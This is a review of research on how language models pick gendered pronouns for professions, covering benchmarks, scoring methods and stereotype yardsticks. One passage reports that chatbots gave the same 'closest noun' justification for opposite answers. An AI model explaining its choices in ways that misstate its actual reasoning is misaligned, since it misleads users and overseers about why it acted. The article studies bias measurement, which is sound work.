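# Whether language models decouple gender from profession words

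## The question and what decoupling would mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have to pick a pronoun for a person whose gender the text doesn't give, as in "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair". A model gives every possible next word, including "he", "she" and "they", a probability based on patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. The blank refers to the mechanic, who could be a man or a woman, so the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" has to come from something other than the meaning of the sentence. Researchers study where this difference comes from and whether a model can separate a profession word from the gender that people associate with it.

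Researchers usually combine the two probabilities into one number, the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of "she" to "he". Suppose a model gives "he" 0.60 and "she" 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 goes to "they", "the" and other words. The ratio is one third, so the log-odds are about −1.10. A model with the two probabilities swapped would get +1.10. Zero means the two pronouns are equally likely, and a negative value means "he" is more likely. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.20, which is useful because a word like "the" can be more probable than any pronoun. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) compared the pronouns only with each other for this reason in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*.

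The mechanic sentence comes from *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 360 such templates and counted their answers instead of reading off probabilities. These counts depend on the temperature, a sampling setting that divides the log-odds before the model draws a word. Kumar and colleagues set it to 0.5, which doubles them. If "he" and "she" are the only options, log-odds of −1.10 give 75 "he" answers in 100 at a temperature of 1, and 90 in 100 at a temperature of 0.5. A percentage of "he" answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

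### Three sources of the answer

The pronoun may come from a stored association, a link between "mechanic" and a gender that the model learned in training and applies to any prompt. It may also come from a stated cue, a word in the text that establishes the mechanic's gender, as when an earlier sentence refers to the mechanic as "she". A third possible source is an irrelevant cue, a feature of the prompt that affects the answer but has no bearing on the mechanic's gender, such as the customer's pronoun or the order in which a question lists "he" and "she".

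In ordinary text, the pronoun already given for a person, the stereotype of their profession and the most recent pronoun often match, and when they do, a model's answer doesn't show which one it used. If a story has already called a technician "he", a model that writes "he" again may be following the story or falling back on the stereotype. Trinley and colleagues built examples in which the three differ. In one, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", with "they" referring to the technician alone. The next sentence is about a customer, who is "she". The model must then fill the blank in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". A model that follows the technician's stated pronoun answers "they", one that relies on the stereotype answers "he", and one that repeats the latest pronoun answers "she".

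Log-odds give a convenient way to keep the accounts:

log-odds of "she" = pull of the profession word + pull of the stated cue + pull of irrelevant cues

Under Bayes' rule, an ideal reasoner would add up independent pieces of evidence in this way and give anything irrelevant a pull of zero. A neural network may not add up its evidence so neatly, but the sum shows how mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the model above, which has a pull of −1.10 from "mechanic", is also given an earlier sentence in which the customer is "she". If that irrelevant pronoun adds +1.10, the total is zero and the model looks perfectly balanced despite making two mistakes.

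### Three senses of "decoupled"

It follows that "the model has decoupled gender from professions" can mean at least three different things:

- The model has no default gender. When the text gives no evidence of a person's gender, it leans neither way.
- A stated cue always overrides the default. Once the text has given the mechanic a pronoun, the model uses that pronoun, whatever the stereotype.
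- Irrelevant cues change nothing. The answer for the mechanic stays the same whether the customer is "he" or "she".

A model can have no default gender and still get stated pronouns wrong. For example, choosing between "he" and "she" by coin toss favors neither gender and does not depend on the customer, but it gets a stated pronoun wrong half the time.

Human readers associate a default gender with some profession words, yet they use stated gender cues almost perfectly. Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016), in *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, describe an experiment in which English speakers read that nurses were walking through a station. The readers then had some difficulty with a follow-up sentence about "several of the men", but had no such difficulty when the first sentence was about musicians. According to earlier work that Trinley and colleagues cite,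 however, people make virtually no errors when they have to reuse a pronoun that the text has already given someone. Finding a default gender in a model therefore does not prove that the model will ignore stated cues.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has almost no default gender but is still sensitive to irrelevant cues. Kumar and colleagues found that its share of feminine answers centred on one half when the sentence stood alone, but shifted a lot when a preceding sentence contained a pronoun for the other person.

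GPT-OSS-20B's average was near one half, but its answers for individual roles varied around that average and still correlated with how female people judge each role to be. A default gender has two parts, an overall lean and a variation from one profession to the next. A model that answered "he" 70 percent of the time for every profession would have a strong overall lean but no link to the profession. GPT-OSS-20B has almost no overall lean and some link to the profession. The word "decoupling" most naturally refers to the second part, which the average alone does not show.

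### Yardsticks for a stereotype

A researcher needs an outside measure of how male a job is before calling "he" the stereotyped answer for a mechanic. The obvious one is labour statistics, such as those of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which give the share of women in each occupation. The main alternative is to ask people. *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns* (Misersky, Gygax and colleagues, 2013) reports ratings for 422 English role nouns from 281 participants at the University of Sussex, most of them young women. Participants rated each group on an 11-point scale from all men to all women, in steps of ten percentage points. They were instructed to estimate the real proportions, not the ideal ones, so the ratings measure beliefs about the workforce. The average across the nouns was 44 percent women.

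Kumar and colleagues used these ratings instead of labour data, partly because half of their roles, such as customer, are not jobs and so don't appear in labour statistics. They also pointed to earlier findings that models' answers match social perceptions more closely than they match employment figures.

Stereotype ratings and real gender ratios put professions in mostly the same order, so a model that correlates with one will tend to correlate with the other. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, compared the ratings with real British ratios, mostly from the Office for National Statistics. They found a correlation of 0.755 over 290 roles, and 0.849 over the 205 roles with trustworthy figures.

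Part of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Official categories can be too broad. For example, "zoologist" falls within a group for all biological scientists and biochemists, and "manager" appears in 1,336 job descriptions. Small numbers can also make the ratios unreliable. The source lists female shoemakers as too few to estimate, which becomes a ratio of zero, but Garnham and colleagues calculated that women's true share could be as high as 43 percent. In other cases the raters were wrong, and they overestimated the share of men among barbers by more than 50 percentage points.

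There is also a systematic gap, and it bears directly on whether a model "exaggerates". Gygax and colleagues fitted a line to the 205 reliable roles:

rated share of women = 0.242 + 0.479 × true share of women

The line predicts a rating of about 27 percent for a job with 5 percent women and about 70 percent for a job with 95 percent women. People's stated beliefs are much less extreme than the workforce figures, perhaps in part because raters avoid the ends of a scale. A model that writes "she" 5 percent of the time for a job with 5 percent women therefore matches the labour statistics exactly but exaggerates the gender skew relative to the ratings. A correlation does not show this difference because it ignores the slope.

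Gender counts from text are a third yardstick, arguably the closest to what a model learns from. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) compares US labour data with gender counts from a large collection of web news. Managers were 38.5 percent female in the labour data, but only 5.18 percent of the mentions of managers in the text were female. A model that accurately reproduced the proportions in such text would therefore associate managers with men far more strongly than the labour data do, even if it added no bias of its own.

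### Which answer would be unbiased

Kumar and colleagues expect a perfectly unbiased model to produce "he" and "she" with equal probability. Many tests share this target, which is a reasonable but normative choice. Most mechanics are men, so a guess that a randomly picked mechanic is a man would usually be right. Whether a language model's writing should reflect those odds depends on what people want from it, which we can't determine by measuring the model.

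The alternative to an even split as a target is the actual workforce. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, scored the same models against both. A model earned normative credit for an occupation if its gender split fell between 45 and 55 percent, and descriptive credit if it put the occupation in the same class as the census did (mostly female, mostly male or balanced). RoBERTa-base, an older model that fills in hidden words, earned normative credit for 0.15 percent of US occupations and descriptive credit for 42.81 percent. The descriptive score is less impressive than it seems, because all of it came from female-dominated occupations. The model got none of the male-dominated ones right, as would happen if it leaned female for nearly every occupation.

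Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, turned the choice of target into a parameter. Their bias score is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, averaged over professions. Dental assistants in their US data are 92 percent women. For a model that splits them evenly, the score against an equal target is 0. Against the workforce it is

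½ × [0.92 × ln(0.92/0.50) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.50)] ≈ 0.21

The output is the same in both cases. Shrestha and Srinivasan found that instruction-tuned models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families showed no bias when the target was equality and notable bias when it was the real workforce. Their method may have contributed slightly to the even split, because it measured association by the model's loss on a whole sentence (roughly, how badly the model predicts it), and one gendered word makes up only part of that loss.

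"Matching the workforce" is ambiguous, because a model can match the majority gender in each job and still get the proportions badly wrong. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) covers more than 1.5 million invented worker profiles from four models. DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile in the typical occupation the same gender. Not all the errors followed the stereotype. Three of the four models made most doctors women, whereas women are 46 percent of doctors in US labour data.

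The other candidate is "they". Kumar and colleagues left it out of their test because it presupposes no gender and so fits any mechanic, which makes it less informative than "he" or "she" and not an equal rival to them. That is sound reasoning for a controlled comparison, but it means the test cannot detect whether a model would have declined to guess. The omission could matter in practice. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), a comparison of 22 models on neutral prompts about occupations, GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash used "she" in over 45 percent of completions for stereotypically female jobs and "he" in under 4 percent. The ratio of "she" to "he" is more than eleven to one, but many of the completions may have used neither. A model that used "they" for everybody would have no default gender, but it would get the pronoun wrong for every mechanic whom the text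 had already called "she".

### From word vectors to pronoun tests

Much of this research goes back to work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtracted one member from the other, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the differences. They also placed occupations along the line from "he" to "she". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" fell at the female end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end, and the positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of the stereotypes. To remove the bias, they moved words like "nurse" to an equal distance from "he" and "she", which is the geometric version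 of the fifty-fifty target. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gender direction in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a less distinct one in Mistral-7B. But the 2016 embeddings gave each word the same vector in every sentence, so they could show only stored associations, not whether a model follows a stated gender cue or ignores an irrelevant one. In 2018, Rudinger and colleagues published Winogender and another group published the similar WinoBias, which both use whole sentences to test whether a program links a pronoun to the right person. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, measured gender lean directly from the model's probabilities. It found that after an opening like "The {occupation} was a", the model was more likely to continue with a male word than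 a female one for most occupations.

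## How minimal pairs are built and scored

Each sentence in Winogender, the test set by Rudinger and colleagues, mentions two people and contains one pronoun that could grammatically stand for either of them. Building a minimal pair from such a sentence takes four steps:

1. Choose a profession, such as paramedic.
2. Add a second person, such as a passenger, so that the pronoun has two possible referents (people it could stand for).
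3. Write an ending whose meaning settles the referent. After "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she", the ending "knew it was too late" has to be about the paramedic, while "was already dead" has to be about the passenger.
4. Change "she" to "he" and leave everything else alone.

Rudinger and colleagues wrote two sentence templates for each of 60 occupations. They filled each template with three pronouns ("she", "he" and "they") and two ways of naming the other person in the sentence (a specific term such as "the passenger", or "someone"), which gives 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences. A pair is useless if readers disagree about whom the pronoun refers to, so ten crowd workers judged every sentence. Their answers matched the intended one 94.9 percent of the time, and the majority chose the intended person in all but two sentences, both of which used "they".

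Whether a model's answer should change after the swap depends on the task. If the model has to say who the pronoun refers to, the answer should stay the same, because paramedics of either gender can know that it is too late. The answer should change if the model has to translate "paramedic" into a language that marks gender. It should also change in the RUFF dataset, where the model has to reuse the stated pronoun later in the text. A program that ignored all pronouns would look unbiased on the referent task but fail every translation pair.

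In the original Winogender experiment, a neural system gave different answers to "he" and "she" in only 13 percent of the pairs, against 68 percent for a rule-based system. But the neural system linked 87 percent of male pronouns and 80 percent of female pronouns to the occupation, when the correct figure is 50 percent for both, so at least part of its consistency came from choosing the occupation regardless of what the sentence meant.

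### WinoBias and WinoPron

Each WinoBias sentence mentions two professions. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides the sentences into a pro-stereotypical half and an anti-stereotypical half. "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful" is pro-stereotypical because most US housekeepers are women. Changing "she" to "he" makes the sentence anti-stereotypical, and the stereotype then favors the wrong answer, the chief.

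Zhao and colleagues used US labour statistics to label 40 occupations as stereotypically male or female, depending on whether women made up less or more than 50 percent of workers. The occupations range from carpenter (2 percent women) to secretary (95 percent). Salesperson, at 48 percent, counts as male and editor, at 52 percent, as female, so some of the "anti-stereotypical" sentences barely contradict a stereotype.

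The sentence about the tip requires some knowledge of the world. Other WinoBias sentences have the form "A meets B and then thanks her for something", where grammar alone rules out A, because otherwise the word would be "herself". The best neural system of the time had F1 scores of 76.0 on the pro-stereotypical half and 49.4 on the anti-stereotypical half when it needed world knowledge, and 88.7 and 75.2 when grammar was enough. (F1 combines the share of a system's links that are right with the share of the right links it finds.) The gap was about half as large when grammar was enough, though an older system based on hand-designed features had a larger gap on those sentences.

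*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) found several flaws in Winogender. Some paired templates were not parallel. In one pair, a counselor discloses something to a patient in the first sentence and the patient to the counselor in the second, so the sentences already differ before the pronoun. Another 17 percent of the templates needed rewording for "they", because changing "he was" to "they were" alters two words. Winogender also covered grammatical forms very unevenly, with 89 templates for subject pronouns like "he", 27 for possessives like "his" and only 4 for object pronouns like "him".

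WinoPron has 360 templates, 120 for each pronoun form. Gautam and colleagues used a program to check that paired templates have the same wording up to the pronoun. The templates fit any pronoun without rewording, including the newer pronoun "xe". The corrected set was harder. F1 scores fell by an average of 10 points across nine systems, and the largest version of FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, dropped from 97.5 to 88.8. The second-largest version resolved 94.3 percent of subject pronouns but only 81.9 percent of object pronouns, a weakness that would be hard to detect with only four templates.

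### Separating the profession from its sentence

In WinoPron's sentences, the mechanic has "completed the repair" and the counselor has qualifications in psychology. These details make the sentences natural, but they complicate comparisons between the two professions. If a model writes "he" for the mechanic and "she" for the counselor, the cause could be the profession words or the mentions of repairs and psychology.

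Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, describe the general problem as confounding. A test designer who has a gender in mind may choose both the stereotype and the wording to suit it, and the wording then affects the model's answer by a separate route. Their benchmark, OccuGender, breaks this connection by putting every job into every template. It crosses 40 jobs, half of them heavily male and half heavily female in US labour data, with 50 templates such as "I have a friend who is a [job]", and averages over the templates:

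effect of a job on the predicted gender ≈ (1/50) × sum over the 50 templates of P(gender | job, template)

A template that favors "he" does so for both firefighters and maids, so it can't by itself create a difference between the two professions. Chen and colleagues found this kind of bias in early drafts, where models tended to associate the active voice, as in "he gave me suggestions", with men.

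Their comparison of benchmarks lists Winogender and WinoBias as free of template confounding, which is true only when comparing "he" with "she" within one template, where the wording is fixed. Comparisons between professions are still confounded, because each Winogender profession has its own sentences. OccuGender is better for measuring how strongly a profession word affects the gender a model chooses, but it can't show whether a model follows a stated pronoun, because its prompts leave the gender for the model to supply.

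### Four ways to read an answer

The most direct method is to read token probabilities (a token is a word or part of a word). After "I met a nurse the other day", a researcher records the probability that the next word is "he", "she" or "they". This picks up small leanings that would take many samples to detect, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a decision about which words to count. Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities of a list of expressions for each gender, multiplying token probabilities when an expression has several tokens, and then divide by the total for male, female and all other expressions. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that sums the probabilities of 11 male and 11 female words after prompts like "accountant is". The lists include "boys" and "masculinities", so the score covers more than pronouns. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues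 (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, compare the probabilities of whole sentences instead, and call a model neutral on a pair if neither version is more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

A forced-choice test can be scored without access to the model's probabilities. Kumar and colleagues asked models to pick one of two pronouns to fill the blank, and more than 99.5 percent of the responses were usable. Because models are sensitive to the order of options, the researchers put the masculine pronoun first in half of the prompts and the feminine pronoun first in the other half.

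In free generation, the model writes unconstrained text and the researcher then looks for the gender in it. This is closest to ordinary use, and its results don't always agree with those of probability tests. Identifying the gender can also fail. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) used software to locate the profession in each Italian translation and determine its gender. The software found no gender in 9.4 to 12.8 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the researchers counted all of these as errors.

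Other tests supply the pronoun and have the model identify the person it refers to. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) gave a question-answering model a sentence about a technician and a customer and asked which of them "he" referred to. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, instead checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct person as the sentence's ending. Both methods measure whether a stereotype interferes with reading, not which gender the model assumes by default. A small model may also fail because it can't do the task at all, so WinoPron includes versions of its sentences with only one person as a baseline.

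### Why accuracy misleads

Zhao and colleagues say that a model passes WinoBias if it is equally accurate on both halves. Some very poor strategies meet this standard. The table gives their expected scores on a translation test in which half the professions are stereotypically male and half female, and every profession appears once with "he" and once with "she".

| Strategy | Pro-stereotypical half | Anti-stereotypical half | Overall | Both members of a pair right |
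| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the stereotype | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always use the masculine | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Follow the pronoun | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall accuracy is the same for the first three strategies. The gap between the halves identifies the model that follows stereotypes but not the one that treats everyone as a man. Both models score zero only in the last column.

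This column is Minimal Pair Accuracy, or MPA, which Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, introduced for translation from English into Italian. They took sentences from WinoMT, a translation test assembled from Winogender and WinoBias, and matched each pro-stereotypical sentence with its anti-stereotypical twin:

MPA = (pairs with both members right ÷ all pairs) × 100%

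The accuracies on the two halves limit what MPA can be but don't determine it. Call them P for the pro-stereotypical half and A for the anti-stereotypical half. A pair with both members right counts as a success in each half, so MPA can't exceed the smaller of P and A. The model also gets one member wrong in (100% − P) of the pairs and the other member wrong in (100% − A). If these failures never fall in the same pair, they spoil as many pairs as possible, and P + A − 100% of the pairs survive. Therefore:

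max(0, P + A − 100%) ≤ MPA ≤ min(P, A)

Suppose two invented models each translate the same 100 pairs and score 80 percent on the pro-stereotypical half and 60 percent on the other. Both have an overall accuracy of 70 percent. Both also have a gap of 20 points between the halves, which *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) uses as a measure of bias. Their MPA can be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, and these two models sit at the ends of the range:

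| | Both right | Only pro-stereotypical right | Only anti-stereotypical right | Neither right | MPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40% |
| Model B | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60% |

If every translation is either masculine or feminine, a model that gets exactly one member of a pair right has used the same gender in both, ignoring the pronoun. Model A does this in 60 pairs and Model B in 20. In its other 20 failed pairs, Model B gets both members wrong. It may have reversed the genders, or the software may have found no gender in its translations.

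In the 2025 experiment, OPUS-MT, an English–Italian translation model, scored 55.7 and 34.2 percent on the two halves, so its MPA could have been anywhere from 0 to 34.2 percent. If success on one half were independent of success on the other, MPA would have been about 19 percent, but it was 6.12 percent. More recent translation models do much better, and the highest score in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) is 87.0 percent.

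When the task is to name the person a pronoun refers to, a model that always picks the first person mentioned gets both the "he" and "she" versions right whenever that person is the correct answer. Gautam and colleagues therefore also score pairs that keep the pronoun but swap the ending, so that the correct person changes. Always picking the first person scores zero on these pairs, and guessing scores 25 percent. The second-largest FLAN-T5 had an F1 score of 89.0 on WinoPron but got both endings right in only 51.4 percent of these pairs.

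### What a pair cannot rule out

Rudinger and colleagues warned that their sentences can show bias in a system but can't prove its absence. One reason is that a model may use a shortcut to find the right person. In the invented sentence "The janitor told the visitor that she had put the mop away", a model could choose the janitor just because "janitor" and "mop" often occur together. It would make the same choice with "he" and get both sentences right.

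*Back to Square One* (2021) explains that each sentence in the older Winograd Schema Challenge, which these tests are based on, has a twin in which a change to one special word changes the answer. This makes it harder to guess the answer from a giveaway word. Winogender and WinoPron replace the whole ending, so a giveaway like "mop" can appear in one version and not the other. Gautam and colleagues accept that this makes their scores generous, and say that WinoPron is unsuitable for testing reasoning.

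The word "mop" may also have a gender association of its own, which matters when the model has to choose the pronoun. Belem and colleagues measured such associations in the Pile, a large public training corpus, using pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

δ(word) = PMI(word, "she") − PMI(word, "he")

They then removed every sentence containing a word whose δ was too far from zero. Their strictest limit left only about 26 percent of WinoBias. The filter also applies to the profession word, so it removes the professions with the strongest gender associations, which a study of stereotypes most needs. Still, the 28 models they tested were neutral on only 9 to 41 percent of sentences without strongly gendered words, so such words can't fully explain why a model favors one gender.

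Order of mention can make a model look biased about professions when it isn't. Selvam and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to match "she" with the nearer person. Its answer may change when "he" replaces "she", and Winogender would count this as occupational bias. Swapping the ending while keeping "she" would reveal this tendency, because the model would pick the nearer person both times.

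Published test items can also end up in training data, and a model that has memorized both members of a pair may do well on it without following pronouns elsewhere. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured this contamination for 82 datasets by checking whether all the parts of a test item appear in a single document of a training corpus. The check finds only exact matches, so it misses reworded copies. To prevent such leaks, the creators of WinoGrande, a related test of pronoun resolution, kept the test answers private, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). Gautam and colleagues did not release WinoPron as plain text or test it on closed models, whose owners might train on the prompts. They advise caution with any model trained on data from after August 2024, which now includes many of the models in use.

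The most serious limitation is probably that the scores depend on the template. Selvam and colleagues made small changes to Winogender sentences that should not affect who the pronoun refers to, such as adding an adjective or a clause like "who just returned from the beach". On the original sentences, a system based on the language model SpanBERT appeared less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When a clause was added after the second person mentioned, the SpanBERT system appeared more biased than UnifiedQA.

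*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) found even larger swings in other tests. One measured whether RoBERTa associates personality traits more with men or with women. With the template "[person] is [trait]", RoBERTa associated 21.74 percent of positive traits more with men. The figure rose to 66.52 percent when "is" was changed to "was", and fell to 6.09 percent when "is" was changed to "can be described as". The Gopher paper reports a similar effect for occupations. Bias decreased slightly with model size when the template contained "was", but not when it contained "is".

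A minimal pair does not protect against this, because both members come from the same template. The usual remedy is to use many templates, as OccuGender does. Selvam and colleagues also suggest reporting a measure of uncertainty instead of a single number. WinoPron's strict construction rules make new templates slow to write, and it has only one set for each pairing of a profession with a second person, so Gautam and colleagues describe their result for any profession as one point in a distribution.

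## What models assume when the text is silent about gender

In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", "she" could refer to either person. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, used ambiguous sentences like this to test whether chatbots rely on stereotypes to decide whom the pronoun refers to. Each of their 15 sentence templates pairs a profession that people see as male with one they see as female, and has four versions, with the professions in either order and with "he" or "she". A model that picks the nurse whenever the pronoun is "she" and the doctor whenever it is "he" must be using gender, because always picking the subject of the sentence, or always the person more likely to be late, would give answers that don't depend on the pronoun.

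Four unnamed chatbots answered each of the 60 sentences three times. On average they were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female profession when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". They mentioned the ambiguity only 5 percent of the time. The stereotypes had little effect when the researchers added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse". The models then picked the person whose name fitted the pronoun 97 to 99 percent of the time.

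The chatbots' explanations were a poor guide to why they matched a pronoun to one person rather than another. In a sentence about a teaching assistant and a professor, one chatbot explained that "he" meant the professor because "professor" was the closest noun. When the pronoun was "she", it picked the teaching assistant and gave the same reason.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (Giachino, Rondina and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to Italian. Many Italian job titles reveal gender, so the study used three pairs that don't: manager and assistant, school principal and teacher, and chef and sous-chef. It collected 3,600 answers from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Given "she", GPT-4o mini picked the assistant over the manager 97 percent of the time, and Gemini did so every time.

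Every pair consists of a boss and a subordinate, however, so the test can't separate a link between women and assistants from a link between women and lower rank. The answers for "she" also need to be compared with those for "he". GPT-4o mini picked the assistant for only 6 percent of the "he" sentences, so the pronoun accounts for nearly all of its assistant picks for "she". In the school sentences, it picked the teacher 93 percent of the time for "she" and 68 percent for "he", so the pronoun added 25 points to a general preference for the teacher.

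### Level and ranking

Both experiments supply the pronoun, so they mainly show which of the two professions a model links more closely with women. To measure which gender a model assumes by default, a researcher has to let it produce the pronoun or name.

The results then have a level, which is the average share of "she" over all professions, and a ranking, which is the order of the professions by that share. The two can move separately, as in these invented models:

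| Share of "she" | Mechanic | Lawyer | Nurse | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5% | 40% | 90% | 45% |
| Model B | 28% | 83% | 99% | 70% |
| Model C | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Model D | 47% | 50% | 53% | 50% |

Model B is Model A with 2 added to the log-odds of "she" for every profession. Its level is 25 points higher, but it ranks the professions the same way. The gap between mechanic and nurse is also the same in log-odds, about 5.1, but it falls from 85 to 71 percentage points because the same change in log-odds moves a percentage less when it is near 100. A researcher who looked only at percentages might conclude that Model B had weaker stereotypes. Model C has the same level as Model A, but its pronouns don't depend on the profession. Model D ranks the professions exactly as Model A does, but the differences between them are too small to matter much, so a ranking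 should come with a measure of spread.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found something close to Model B in real systems. They asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character in a given occupation and to include the character's full name, and repeated the request 75 times for each of 106 occupations. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, four versions of Gemini, three sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.2 3B. Software then inferred the character's gender from the name, and its labels matched human labels in 98.77 percent of a sample of 3,000 stories.

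Women made up roughly 65 to 80 percent of the characters, depending on the model. Averaged over occupations, their share was 14 to 29 percentage points higher than in US labour data, and the gap with human ratings of the same jobs was even larger. At least 80 percent of the characters were women in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that share in only 5. Even so, the ranking of occupations by share of women followed the human ratings in all ten models, and followed them more closely than it followed the labour data.

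Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of professions agree. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.74 means that the rankings agree on 87 percent of pairs. Gemma 2 2B agreed with the human ratings at that level, and with the labour data on 83 percent of pairs. For GPT-4o, agreement was 78 percent with the ratings and 77 percent with the labour data. In 2023, Kotek and colleagues had also found closer agreement with ratings than with labour data. Tau was 0.67 for ratings and 0.50 for labour data in the "he" sentences, but the gap was smaller in the "she" sentences, at 0.49 and 0.46.

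It is therefore plausible that models follow beliefs more than facts, but the margin is often small and the comparison may favour the ratings. Kotek and colleagues chose their professions using those same ratings. In the storytelling study, one official figure sometimes had to cover several job titles, such as "writer" and "author", which makes the labour ranking coarser. The evidence that models agree with both the ratings and the labour figures is much stronger than the evidence that they agree more with the ratings.

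### The level in other tests

The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* gave 22 models short prompts such as "My friend is a doctor", covering 80 jobs, half dominated by men and half by women, and counted the pronouns in the continuations. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote "she" 72 percent of the time, "he" 26 percent and "they" 2 percent. Zephyr, Vicuna and LLaMA 4 also favoured "she", while Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen 3 and Mistral used "he" and "she" more evenly. None of the models produced a newer pronoun such as "xe" unprompted.

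These averages don't show which jobs get "she" more often than others. If every job counts equally, Claude's 72 percent could come from using "she" for 72 percent of people in every job, or for everyone in the 40 female-dominated jobs and 44 percent of people in the rest.

The same comparison included prompts about hobbies, personality traits and favourite colours that mentioned no profession. On these prompts, the share of "she" was 86 percent for LLaMA 4 and 83 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini's lean toward women was larger without a job title than with one. This suggests that Gemini tends to treat an unspecified friend as a woman, and that the job titles, taken together, shifted its answers toward men.

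Other tasks shift the balance in the opposite direction. *ProText* (2026) examined how models handle longer texts. When the input used "they" or no pronoun, the models added gendered pronouns that followed the stereotype, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For nouns without a clear stereotype, such as "healthcare worker", they chose masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones. When the input contained "he" or "she", they got the gender wrong less than 5 percent of the time.

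All of these comparisons assume a single stereotype for each profession, usually an American one. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually performs 22 roles (12 occupations and 10 domestic activities). The answers differed by country. Americans saw secretaries and hairdressers as strongly female, while Indians saw secretaries as male and hairdressers as nearly neutral. The US group had only 30 members, but its answers correlated at 0.95 with official employment figures.

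The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same questions. The answers from the five general-purpose models correlated with the local survey at 0.81 on average. Naming a country can therefore change how strongly a model associates a profession with a gender. But a question about who usually does a job in India tests what a model has learned about India, and a model can describe a workforce accurately without using that information to choose a character's gender.

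When Kazemi and colleagues asked for scripts and other media featuring someone in each role, the male share rose from 44 to 66 percent overall and from 16 to 79 percent for "cook". In the three countries outside the US, the shift was small and not statistically significant with English prompts. It was four to six times larger with Hindi and Yoruba prompts, but Hausa prompts showed no such effect.

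The finding of more men in scripts seems to contradict the finding of more women in stories. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to the roles, nationalities and languages in their prompts, and to how each study identifies gender. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so they remain possible explanations. Still, the claim that models over-represent women is too broad, because the share of women depends on the task as well as the model. The ranking of professions by gender has been more consistent, at least in English.

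### Tracing the association to training text

Most developers don't publish their training data, so it's hard to check whether a model learned its associations from that data. OLMo 7B is an exception because its developers also released Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens from which they drew its training text. For *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, 84.8 percent.

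They then had three versions of the model write about the same occupations: the base model, a version further trained on instructions and example answers (SFT), and a version also trained on which of two answers people or other models prefer (Instruct). The table gives women's average share in the output relative to the training text.

| Version of OLMo 7B | Women's share compared with Dolma |
| --- | --- |
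| Base | 8.5 points lower |
| SFT | 10.5 points higher |
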